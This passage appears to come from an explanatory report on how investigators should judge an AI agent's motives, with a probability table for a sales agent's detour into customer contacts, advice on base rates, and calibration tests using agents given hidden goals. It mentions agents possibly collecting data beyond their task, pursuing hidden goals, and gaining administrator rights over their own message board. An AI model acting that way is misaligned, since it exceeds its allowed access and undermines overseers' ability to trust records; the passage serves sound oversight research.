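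Both sides can accept mental language that comes with a prediction. "The agent wanted to understand the scorer" is reasonable if it means the agent would probably have stopped attacking once it had the scorer's code. The word "wanted" adds nothing if the writer can't name anything the agent would have done differently without the motive.

### What a sound verdict states

A report on an agent's motive should set out the rival explanations with a probability for each, including some allowance for explanations that nobody has thought of. Suppose the investigator of the sales agent has seen three clean reruns, has allowed for the possibility that the agent recognised the test, and reserves 4% for unlisted explanations. The verdict might look like this:

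| Explanation | Probability | Evidence for it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was doing only the operator's task, wastefully | 45% | Agents often look up things they don't need | The detour hardly ever appears in ordinary runs |
| It misread the task | 45% | A sales summary could plausibly name the best customers | The detour stays rare when the original wording returns |
| It was collecting contacts | 6% | The detour wasted steps on the summary but led straight to the contacts | The trace shows that it never used or saved them |
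| Something else | 4% | None | A thorough search for other explanations |

The report should add that the 6% covers both a planted instruction and a goal of the agent's own. It should also show how much the figures change under other reasonable assumptions. For instance, a reader who doubts that the agent could have recognised the test would put the figure in the third row well below 1%.

A report that includes a striking example of a behaviour should also give its base rate. Summerfield and colleagues recommend stating how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. For example, "the agent opened the contacts in 30 of 200 ordinary runs" is more useful than "the agent sometimes opens the contacts" because it lets a reader judge how odd the detour was. The report should also state whether the investigator chose the trace for its strangeness.

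Wijk and colleagues set a good example for handling missing evidence. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held their message board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators disclose this, explain why they think tampering is unlikely, and admit they can't rule it out. They also mark which quotations from the agents' reasoning are paraphrases. A report that relied on AI readers should name the model and state whether it saw the chain of thought, how often a person checked its work, and whether the model was related to the agent under investigation.

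Stated probabilities also let researchers test the investigator. They can give some agents a known hidden goal, mix those agents' traces with ordinary ones, and ask for a verdict on each. If the investigator is well calibrated, about 45% of the explanations rated at 45% should be true. An investigator who commits too early, as GPT-5.4 did with the simulated agents, would be right less often than the stated probabilities imply, and others could then discount that investigator's verdicts on real incidents accordingly.
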